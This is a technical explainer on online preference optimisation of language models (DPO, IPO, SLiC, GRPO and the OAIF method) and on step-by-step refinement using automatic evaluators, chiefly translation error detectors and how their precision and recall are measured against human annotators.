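# Online preference optimisation and step-by-step refinement of language models with feedback from automatic evaluators

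## What do these methods do, and what must one know to follow them?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on large collections of text, then usually train it further so that its answers suit the people who read them. This further training requires judgements of which answers are good. Human judgements are expensive, so researchers often use an automatic evaluator instead, which is a program or model that judges text by itself. They can use its judgements in two ways. Preference optimisation uses them to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt, and is called online if the evaluator judges text that the model writes during this training. In refinement, a model uses the judgements of one finished answer to rewrite that answer, and the weights do not change.

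### One flawed translation

*LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) follows one sentence through refinement. The researchers gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, a Chinese sentence that a human translator had rendered as "I've waited one and a half hours for one meal." PaLM 2 translated it as "A meal had been waiting for an hour and a half", making the meal, not the speaker, the one waiting. An error detector, a separate model trained to locate and label mistakes, marked "A meal had been waiting" as a major mistranslation. The researchers put this feedback into a new prompt, asked for a better translation, ran the detector on the result, and repeated these steps. Four attempts failed, and in one of them PaLM 2 copied the error message into its translation. The detector found no error in the fifth, "A meal took an hour and a half to arrive".

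Training uses the evaluator's judgements to update the model's weights. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model answers each training prompt twice. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts, chooses the better answer, and a training step then raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. If PaLM 2 had produced both the waiting-meal and arriving-meal sentences this way, and the judge had chosen the arriving meal, the step would make that sentence more likely next time. It might also improve similar, unevaluated sentences. Refining one sentence doesn't guarantee that the next will be better, and every answer needs the extra computation again, but refinement requires no access to the weights.

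### Policies and preferences

The training methods borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. The model under training is the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this as a product over tokens:

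π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Since such products are tiny, researchers work with their logarithms. Natural logarithms are measured in nats. A response whose log-probability rises by 5 nats becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. If the response has 50 tokens, the probability of each token rises by about 10 per cent on average.

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, y⁺ and y⁻, with the label that y⁺ is better. To get from such labels to a quantity that a model can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward r and makes the chance that one beats the other depend on the difference:

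P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points raises that to 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Under this assumption, no set of rewards can reproduce the preferences of a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

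A reward model is a network that estimates r. To build one, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, researchers usually take a language model that has already undergone supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and add a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the network to make −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) small on average over many human-labelled pairs.

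### Reward minus drift

One could now train the policy simply to score as high as possible. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons against it. A reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and a policy free to roam will leave that region. It may also collapse into giving one high-scoring answer over and over. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began:

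maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

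For a given reward r, the exact solution is a policy that multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring response becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as probable when β is 0.1. A small β therefore makes the policy depend heavily on the reward, including its mistakes. This can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

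### The DPO loss

For several years the way to pursue this objective was to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes both steps by turning the exact solution around. If the best policy for a reward is known, the reward can be read off from the policy:

r(x, y) = β · [ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

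Here Z(x) is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. Write g(y) for the bracket, the number of nats that a response has gained relative to the reference model. The loss for one preference pair is then

DPO loss = −log σ( β · [ g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) ] )

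The quantity β · g(y) acts as an implicit reward, so the policy serves as its own reward model. The difference g(y⁺) − g(y⁻), called the margin, measures how far training has moved the better response ahead of the worse one, relative to the reference model. Multiplying the margin by β gives a difference in reward, which σ converts into the probability of the observed label. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is small when the probability is high.

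At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both gains are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If the better response later gains 5 nats and the worse one loses 5, the margin is 10, and with β = 0.1 the implicit rewards differ by 1. The model then gives the observed label a probability of 73 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.313. If the margin were −10 instead, the loss would be 1.313.

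Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step raises the likelihood of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a weight of σ(−β · margin). In the example, this weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 after the improvement and 0.73 for the pair that went wrong. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly therefore count for less. When the researchers removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

Because the DPO loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the log-probability of the better response drops by 5 nats and that of the worse one by 15, the margin is again 10 and the loss again 0.313. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that DPO often lowers both probabilities, and that the lost probability goes to responses that appear in no pair. He says the practical effect of this shift is poorly understood, but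 that it may be one reason online methods do better. Despite this problem, Zephyr-β used DPO in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B used it or a variant.

### IPO, SLiC and GRPO

Two other losses use the same preference pairs. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, (margin − 1/(2β))². SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − β · margin), which falls linearly as the margin grows until it reaches zero. With β = 0.1, the three losses compare as follows.

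| Margin in nats | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 225 | 0 |

DPO's loss always falls a little further as the policy widens its margin for the preferred response over the rejected one, measured relative to the reference model. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to address this. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they noted that, without a separate reward model, DPO can lack regularisation and end in a policy that always gives the same answer. IPO sets a target margin and penalises overshooting it as much as falling equally short. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) adds that, with this fixed target, a policy can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model strongly favours the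 worse response.

The SLiC formula above is a later adaptation. The original version in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the hinge to the policy's own log-probabilities. A second term rewards the policy for reproducing good example texts, which keeps it near its starting point without needing a copy of the reference model in memory.

The same value of β means a different strength in each loss. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC. With these values, IPO's target is half a nat, and the SLiC loss reaches zero only at a margin of 500.

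Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that learns from scores instead of pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual algorithm for training against a reward model, that uses less memory. PPO needs a value model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward so that the policy can learn from results that beat the prediction. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the prediction. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers scores 1 and the others 0, the correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes tokens in above-average responses more likely and the rest less likely, with clipping to limit the effect of a single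 update. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and added the KL penalty to the loss with a coefficient of 0.04. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts the saving as one model out of three, with only the policy and the reference model left in memory. The reference model is also optional, since it is needed only for the KL term. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits that term and takes its rewards from a rule-based check against known answers to mathematical problems.

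### Offline, online, on-policy

None of these formulas specifies where the responses come from. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies training by how often new responses are added. Offline training uses pairs fixed in advance. Online training adds pairs generated by intermediate versions of the policy. On-policy training is the special case in which every pair comes from the newest version. In a run of 600 steps, collecting pairs once at the start makes the training offline, collecting them in six rounds makes it online with pairs up to 100 steps old, and collecting them at every step makes it on-policy. The version that generated the current pairs is called the behaviour model, and it need not be the reference model.

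Guo and colleagues distinguish two gaps in offline training. First, another model may have written the response pairs, so the policy differs from their source from the start. Second, even if the policy wrote the pairs, its weights change with each training step while the pairs stay fixed. In the meal example, a fixed data set may correct many mistakes that PaLM 2 never makes and omit the one it does make. A reward model only partly corrects this mismatch, because it grades new responses using what it learned from old ones.

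Terminology varies between papers. In their 2026 survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues sort methods by whether the current model produced the text, so they count responses replayed from earlier versions as off-policy, even if those responses came from the same run. What Xu and colleagues call online training can therefore be either on-policy or off-policy in the survey's terms.

### What the evaluator hands back

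The least detailed feedback is a yes or no. In the *LLMRefine* experiments, one prompt told PaLM 2 only that its translation contained errors. A score also indicates how good the translation is, and another prompt included a score of 80 out of 100 for the same translation.

DPO, IPO and SLiC require a choice between two responses. It is debatable whether choices are better feedback than scores. A choice gives a single bit of information, whereas scores also show how far apart two responses are. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that scores from an AI evaluator agreed with human judgements more often than its choices did. However, SLiC-HF (Zhao and colleagues) trained one 11-billion-parameter model to compare summaries and another to grade them singly, and the comparing model matched human labels slightly more often (73.23 per cent against 71.34). These results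 need not conflict, because *Direct Advantage Regression* studied AI feedback, while SLiC-HF trained both of its evaluators on human comparisons.

Marked spans show where the fault lies, as when the detector marked "A meal had been waiting". People can mark spans too. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in two responses before choosing between them. A written critique can also explain what is wrong or how to fix it. *UltraFeedback* (2023) collected both scores and critiques from GPT-4 for 255,864 responses. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the evaluator, Claude Opus 4.5, writes a detailed report on a research plan before scoring the plan.

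Fine feedback converts easily into coarse feedback. *LLMRefine* deducts 5 points for a major error on a scale that goes down to −25, which is how one marked span became 80 out of 100. Comparing two such scores gives a choice between two outputs. Coarse feedback can't be converted back into fine feedback, and the standard DPO loss uses only the choice, so a translation rejected over a comma gets the same label as one rejected for reversing the meaning.

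## How does an automatic evaluator find and grade errors, and how accurate is it?

An LLM judge can choose the better of two translations from a short prompt, without any training for the task, because it doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the worse one. The developer gives it the source text and both translations, asks which is better, and reads either its written answer or the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

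The order of the translations can sway the result. *LLMRefine* cites earlier findings that language models have this position bias and also favour their own output. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. If a judge gives translation A an 80 per cent chance of being better when A comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second, the average is 60 per cent, so A wins. If the judge gives 70 per cent to whichever translation comes first, the average is 50 per cent and the pair yields no preference. Averaging cancels a bias that is equally strong in both orders, but it doubles the number of evaluations and doesn't help when the judge can't distinguish the translations.

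A reward model grades each response separately, so the order of the responses doesn't matter. It can learn from preference pairs, but translation researchers often have human scores it can learn from directly. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two evaluators built from Gemma 3, an open-weight Google language model. MetricX-25 was trained to predict the scores people had given to translations, and it returns a grade without a reason. GemSpanEval detects errors and writes out each faulty stretch of text with its severity and type.

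WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, tests such evaluators against human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large LLM judges did best at ranking whole translation systems. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 and Claude 4 scored 0.833 on a measure that reaches 1 when an evaluator is exactly as confident as the human raters that one system beats another. Small judges did much worse, with 0.663 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.527 for Mistral 7B. On single segments, three older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference outranked both the LLM judges and the trained metrics, which surprised the organisers. The segment results are the more worrying ones for preference training and refinement, because both depend on judgements of single texts, and a newly generated text usually has no reference.

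Some translation systems in that round produced the wrong language or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The organisers measured how well each evaluator caught translations that a human had rated below 10 out of 100, with a penalty for false alarms. For Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86 per cent, GPT-4.1 scored 74 and one fine-tuned GPT evaluator scored 7. For Bhojpuri, the human scored 78 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 39.

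### Marking errors with MQM

Error detectors learn mostly from MQM annotations, in which professional translators mark each span of a translation that contains an error and label the error's type, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and its severity. A minor error usually carries a penalty of 1 point and a major error 5, and the score is the sum of the penalties. In a simpler scheme called ESA (error span annotation), annotators mark errors and their severity but not their type, and also give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100.

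Geng, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Unify word-level and span-level tasks*, reproduce an annotated headline. The English source is "Government Retires 15 More Senior Tax Officials On Graft Charges", and the German translation is "Regierung zieht 15 weitere leitende Steuerbeamte wegen Graft-Vorwürfen zurück". The German verb, "zieht … zurück", means that the government withdraws the officials, and the annotator marked "zieht" as a major error. "Graft-Vorwürfen" leaves the English word "graft" as it stood, and the annotator marked it as minor. The two errors cost 5 + 1 = 6 points. Geng and colleagues divide the penalty by the length of the translation, which is nine words, and subtract the result from 1:

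1 − (1 + 5)/9 = 0.33

The same headline gets −6, or 76 out of 100, on the *LLMRefine* scale, which ignores length. Under the WMT (2026) rules, it starts at 100 and loses 10 points for the major error and 2.5 for the minor one, which leaves 87.5.

These choices can change which translation scores higher. With weights of 1 and 5, a translation with five minor errors ties with one that has a single major error. With the 2026 weights, the translation with five minor errors scores worse, with a penalty of 12.5 points against 10. Dividing by length halves the penalty for the same errors in a text twice as long. With the *LLMRefine* floor of −25, ten major errors score the same as five. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that deducts only 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error but 25 for a passage that fails to be a translation at all.

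### Training a model to mark errors

In 2023 several groups automated this annotation. InstructScore was an early model that gave feedback on translations in words. AutoMQM prompted a general language model with MQM-style instructions and a few examples, so it needed no training. xCOMET was instead a network trained to label the faulty words in a translation and predict an overall score.

The system that Geng and colleagues entered at WMT 2023 is an example of the labelling approach. Their network takes the source and the translation as input and gives each translated word a probability of being correct. A word whose probability falls below one threshold counts as a minor error, and below a second, lower threshold as a major one. Neighbouring error words merge into a span, which takes the worst severity among them. Because human annotations are scarce, the researchers first trained the network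 on artificial errors, which they made by replacing words in good translations with candidates from a translation model. They drew from the two most likely words to imitate a minor error and from the hundred most likely to imitate a critical one. The system came first in the English-German error span task.

For *LLMRefine*, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 to read a source text and its translation and write out the location, type and severity of each error. They trained one detector on 17,185 annotated Chinese-English translations and another on 35,340 English-German ones, all from earlier WMT rounds. Neither detector uses a reference translation, since none would be available when the model translates new text.

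If an evaluator quotes an error instead of labelling it in the translation, the quotation may not show which occurrence of a repeated word is wrong. Juraska and colleagues therefore trained GemSpanEval to quote enough neighbouring words that the quotation matches only one place. Omissions are hard for any detector to mark because the missing content has no characters in the translation. AIP, an entry in the 2025 WMT task, puts an empty tag at the gap, and the 2026 rules provide a separate field for reporting a minor or major omission.

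### Precision and recall

Researchers test an error detector by comparing the errors it marks with those a human annotator marks, often character by character. Precision (P) is the share of the detector's marked characters that the annotator also marked. Recall (R) is the share of the annotator's marked characters that the detector also marked. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

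Suppose a detector marks both halves of the wrong verb in the headline, "zieht" and "zurück". The annotator marked only 5 of these 11 characters, so precision is 5/11, or 0.45. The annotator marked 20 characters in all, so recall is 5/20, or 0.25, and F1 is 0.32. The score is poor even though the detector found the major error, and a German speaker might prefer its marks to the annotator's.

Xu and colleagues compared three detectors in this way on news translations from WMT 2022. They left out that year's other texts because xCOMET's training data included them.

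| Detector | Chinese-English: precision | recall | F1 | English-German: precision | recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMRefine* detector | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| AutoMQM with PaLM 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

The *LLMRefine* detector had the highest precision for both language pairs, even though xCOMET had access to a reference translation. The detector's precision was still low, as annotators had not marked about seven in ten of the characters it marked. It also missed 69 per cent of what the annotators marked in Chinese-English and 79 per cent in English-German, where xCOMET had the higher F1.

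Precision matters more than recall if a model will use the evaluator's output to edit the text. A false alarm prompts the model to change correct words, which may add an error, while a missed error leaves the translation no worse. AutoMQM found 58 per cent of the faulty characters in the German translations, but 95 per cent of the text it marked was correct, so a model that edited the marked text would mostly be rewriting correct text.

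Low recall is also a problem, because an error that the detector misses stays in the text, and a refinement loop that stops when the detector finds nothing will stop too early. On the full WMT 2022 test set, the *LLMRefine* detector flagged only 465 of 2,037 English-German translations, so the other 1,572 were not revised. Xu and colleagues list low recall as a limitation. They also had PaLM 2 revise translations using error marks from professional annotators instead of the detector's. The detector's marks had improved MetricX scores by 2.2 to 2.8 points, and the human marks improved them by only 0.2 to 0.3 points more. The detector therefore seems more useful than its overlap with the annotators would suggest.

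To rank whole translations, an evaluator can add up the penalties it gives each one and compare the totals. Xu and colleagues found that totals from the *LLMRefine* detector matched the human ordering for 53.5 per cent of pairs of Chinese-English translations and 60.1 per cent of English-German pairs, counting ties. Two models trained to output a single score did slightly worse, at 51.6 and 52.3 per cent for Chinese-English and 58.3 and 59.1 per cent for English-German.

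### How the measure changes the ranking

Counting characters gives a long error more weight than a short one, although annotators assign severity without regard to length. In the headline, the minor error has three times as many characters as the major one. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) objects to character counts for this reason. A common alternative counts whole spans and treats two as a match if they overlap by even one character. The paper tested this rule by extending ordinary detectors' spans in both directions, which made the spans less precise but raised the detectors' scores.

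They propose partial credit instead. Each mark can match at most one human-marked error. Precision for a matched pair is the share of the mark that lies inside the error, and recall is the share of the error that the mark covers. They average precision over all marks and recall over all errors, counting anything unmatched as zero, so every span has equal weight. The following F1 scores for the headline compare the detector from the example above with one that marks the entire sentence as a single error.

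| Way of counting | Marks "zieht" and "zurück" | Marks the whole headline |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Spans, any overlap | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Spans, partial credit | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Only partial credit puts the useful detector ahead.

A detector's score also depends on how F1 is averaged over the test set. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each translation and then takes the mean, so a detector that never marks anything gets a perfect score on every error-free translation. In the MQM test sets that Perrella and colleagues examined, between 18.9 and 77 per cent of translations contain no marked error, so this detector scores as high as 0.77. Micro-averaging pools the errors from all translations before computing F1, which gives the same detector 0. When Perrella and colleagues rescored 13 detectors on part of the 2025 WMT data with partial credit, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 detector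 came last under micro-averaging and first under macro-averaging.

WMT has adopted partial credit with micro-averaging for its 2026 task and counts a minor error a quarter as much as a major one. Under these rules, the detector that marks the two halves of the verb as separate major errors would get a headline score of 0.62, because the error it missed was only minor.

### Detectors beside human annotators

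The 2025 WMT task scored systems by character counts, with half credit for marking the right place but the wrong severity. GemSpanEval led with an average F1 of 13.5 per cent over 16 language pairs, ahead of xCOMET-XXL with 12.6 and AIP with 11.6. AIP's developers prompted OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoning models to mark only errors with high confidence. AIP still had the highest recall and the lowest precision of the main entries and baselines, although its precision exceeded its recall under macro-averaging. Prompting for caution thus gave limited control, whereas the developer of a labelling network can adjust its threshold.

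For 14 of the language pairs, a second person had annotated the same translations. Lavie and colleagues scored these annotations against the first set as if they came from a detector. The 14 results average 40 per cent (the published summary gives 47.5), and GemSpanEval averages 13 per cent on the same pairs. Agreement between the two people ranged from 12 per cent for English-Japanese and English-Chinese to 93 per cent for English-Maasai, where annotators often marked a whole segment as wrong. The best detector for English-Chinese, AIP, reached 8.9 per cent, close to the second annotator's 12. For English-Ukrainian it reached 9.0 per cent, while the second annotator reached 36.9. We can therefore learn little about the detectors from their low scores for Chinese and Japanese, since two people hardly agreed on those pairs either.

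Human annotations also miss errors. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), three professional linguists annotated each of 600 English-Russian translations from WMT 2024 and 2025. The original WMT annotators found only 12.3 per cent of the errors that these linguists marked. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that annotations improve when someone reviews and edits them, mostly because the reviewer finds errors that the first pass missed. When a detector correctly marks an error that the annotator missed, it is counted as a false positive, so tests against a single annotator understate the detector's precision.

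Popov and colleagues used two experts as the standard and scored every other annotator and detector against them, including the third expert. Their own detector, ORBIT, has two versions. The simpler one prompts GPT-5.4 once with detailed instructions and examples, and the other merges the findings of three different models. GEMBA-MQM is an older, shorter prompt, which they also ran on GPT-5.4. The last column gives the percentage of pairs in which the annotator or detector identified the better translation by MQM score.

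| Annotator or detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Better translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 44.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| WMT annotator | 61.9 | 12.3 | 20.6 | 42.7 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 36.4 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 43.0 | 24.6 | 31.3 | 58.7 |
| ORBIT, one call | 46.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| ORBIT, merged | 45.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 69.3 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that ORBIT detects errors at expert level for about a twentieth of the cost. This is a large advance on the detectors of 2023, but the claim of expert-level detection needs qualifying. They counted any overlap as a match, which rewards long marks, although they report checking other rules too. The comparison with experts covers one language pair, and matching an expert is a modest standard here, because more than half of the third expert's marks matched nothing the others marked. The expert was also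 still better than ORBIT at identifying the better translation.

An evaluator's accuracy at finding errors doesn't always match its accuracy at ranking translations. xCOMET-XXL had a much lower F1 than GEMBA-MQM but chose the better translation almost as often. Another prompt, adapted from the ESA guidelines, reached an F1 of 36.2 yet chose the better translation in only 53.7 per cent of pairs. An evaluator that detects errors well enough for refinement may therefore produce mediocre preference labels, so researchers need to test it on the task they will use it for.

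ORBIT's experiments also show how much a detector's accuracy depends on the examples it is given. With GPT-5.2, full definitions of the error types gave an F1 of 31.2, lower than the 34.2 from a brief instruction. Adding short examples to the definitions raised F1 to 39.3. Supplying full sample annotations from the WMT campaign then lowered it to 37.0, whereas samples that several experts had agreed on improved it. A detector given incomplete annotations can evidently learn to overlook errors.

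Evidence from other texts is less specific. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared error spans from LLM judges and xCOMET-XXL with expert annotations on translated benchmarks, and describes the agreement only as "non-trivial". The 2026 WMT task, part of the conference on 28 and 29 October, should provide broader evidence. Its organisers plan to run GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 as baselines alongside xCOMET. They have also added a task in which a system only has to recognise segments without errors, which is the decision a refinement system must make before editing.

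### Evaluators outside translation

Other kinds of text need other error types. Xu and colleagues trained more detectors on 2,853 annotated answers to questions and 17,872 annotated summaries. In one answer about the horror film *Drag Me to Hell*, the detector flagged missing information, irrelevant sentences and a redundant phrase. It counted one major and four minor errors, for a score of −9, or 64 out of 100. For summaries, they replaced the sum of penalties with a scale from 1 to 5, set by the severity of a single error.

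For open-ended tasks, developers often replace error types with a checklist or a rubric. A checklist turns a request into yes-or-no questions. For a letter of complaint, the questions might be whether it names the product, states the date of purchase and requests a refund. An LLM judge answers each question, and the share of "yes" answers is the score. A rubric describes poor, adequate and good work on each criterion, and may give some criteria more weight. Both show which requirement a response failed, though not necessarily where, and neither covers faults that its author didn't foresee, such as a rude tone in a letter that meets all three requirements.

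Factual errors in summaries are easier to define, because a summary can be checked against its source document. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, compares each sentence of a summary with the document and returns only whether it contains an error. A second model then examines the sentences that failed, names the faulty span, explains the problem and suggests a correction. The paper also tests giving the second model every sentence, so that it has to find the errors as well as explain them. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did both jobs, the revised summary beat the original in only 1 per cent of cases on a set of media interviews, against 17 per cent when MiniCheck picked out the faulty sentences. GPT-4 did slightly better without MiniCheck,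 with its revisions winning in 25 per cent of cases, against 21 per cent with it.

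## Does training on the model's own fresh outputs beat training on a fixed set of preferences?

An automatic evaluator can judge a response as soon as the policy writes it, whereas human annotators usually finish their work before training begins. In most direct comparisons, online training beats offline training, sometimes by a wide margin. The size of the advantage depends on who labels the pairs, which model wrote the responses in the fixed set and what the final test measures.

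### Two distribution shifts

Offline pairs can differ from the policy's own responses because another model wrote them and because the policy changes during training. Guo and colleagues call these the initial and the gradual distribution shift. Developers can shrink the initial shift by first fine-tuning the policy on the responses in the preference set, but this doesn't reduce the gradual shift.

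The shifts matter because DPO learns only from the responses in its preference pairs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, point out that the loss does not directly raise the probability of an excellent response that appears in no pair. That probability may still change, but only as a side effect of updating weights that all responses share. Likewise, the loss does not directly discourage faults that the policy makes but no pair contains. In online training, those faults appear in the next batch, where the judge can reject them.

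### The OAIF algorithm

Guo and colleagues call their method online AI feedback (OAIF). It needs a set of prompts, a fine-tuned model π₀, an LLM judge and a loss such as DPO. The researchers took the prompts from existing preference data and ignored the responses that came with them. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt x.
2. Sample two responses, y₁ and y₂, from the current policy π.
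3. Ask the judge which is better, in both orders, and label the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻.
4. Compute the DPO loss for this pair, with π₀ as the reference model, and update the weights.

The next step samples from the updated policy, so the training is on-policy. In the experiments, each step used a batch of 128 instead of a single prompt.

The weights affect the loss in two ways. They set the probabilities inside the DPO formula, and they also determine which responses the policy writes and therefore which pair the judge labels. If ℓ is the loss for one pair, the full gradient of the average loss has a term for each effect:

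∇(average of ℓ) = average of ∇ℓ + average of ℓ · ∇log[ π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) ]

OAIF keeps only the first term. It uses stop-gradient to treat the labelled pair as fixed data, so no gradient passes through the sampling or the judging. Each update is then as simple as in offline DPO and needs no value model. Dropping the second term seems to lose little of use, because that term favours pairs with a low loss, and a policy can produce those by writing pairs that are easy to order instead of writing better responses.

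Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three PaLM 2 models they used, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as judge. One task, TL;DR, was to summarise Reddit posts, and two others tested whether a chat assistant was helpful and harmless. The offline runs used the original responses with their human labels. For automatic evaluation, they used a different model, Gemini Pro, to reduce the risk of rewarding a policy that had merely learned PaLM 2-L's preferences. They also asked human raters to compare the trained models.

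On TL;DR, the offline policy's win rate against the starting model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps. The online policy's win rate kept rising and was higher after 4,000 steps. The human raters compared the best version of each policy, choosing between responses and scoring them from 1 to 5.

| Task and loss | Online wins (%) | Ties (%) | Online losses (%) | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
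| TL;DR, DPO | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.8 | 31.5 | 3.7 | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.4 | 27.0 | 1.6 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 | 4.41 | 3.57 |

In a four-way comparison on TL;DR, raters preferred online DPO 58 per cent of the time and offline DPO 7 per cent. They preferred reinforcement learning 6 per cent of the time with a reward model trained on human labels and 3 per cent with one trained on AI labels. The rest were ties.

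Models trained with online DPO also wrote longer responses, which human and automatic evaluators often prefer. When Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length, those from online DPO still had the highest quality among summaries of similar length. On the helpfulness task, average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 when they instructed the judge to favour "helpful and short" responses, and to about 40 with "helpful and very short". A developer can redirect training by editing a prompt, without collecting new labels or retraining a reward model. However, human quality scores fell as the responses got shorter, from 4.08 to 3.72 and then to 3.26, barely above the starting model's 3.19.

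### Fresh responses or better labels?

Online DPO differs from offline DPO in two ways in this comparison. Its pairs are new, and PaLM 2-L, rather than people, labels them. Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with smaller labelling models, which helps to separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows how often Gemini Pro preferred online DPO to each alternative.

| Judge during training | Against starting model (%) | Against offline DPO (%) | Against RL with AI labels (%) | Against RL with human labels (%) |
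|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9 | 46.7 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 87.5 |

Even the smallest judge improved the policy a good deal. But online DPO with either of the smaller judges lost to offline DPO more often than it won, so fresh responses did not make up for worse labels. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring the policy trained with the XS judge at 3.41 and the offline policy at 3.46. In another run, a reward model trained on AI labels replaced the judge. The resulting policy won less than 30 per cent of comparisons with the policy trained with PaLM 2-L as the judge, although both learned from fresh responses.

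The judge does not have to be stronger than the policy. When PaLM 2-XS judged responses from the larger PaLM 2-S on the helpfulness task, online DPO beat offline DPO in 59.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with 89.3 per cent when PaLM 2-L was the judge. Guo and colleagues suggest that choosing between two responses is easier than writing a good one, an idea that also motivates letting a model judge its own responses.

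### Why offline training falls behind

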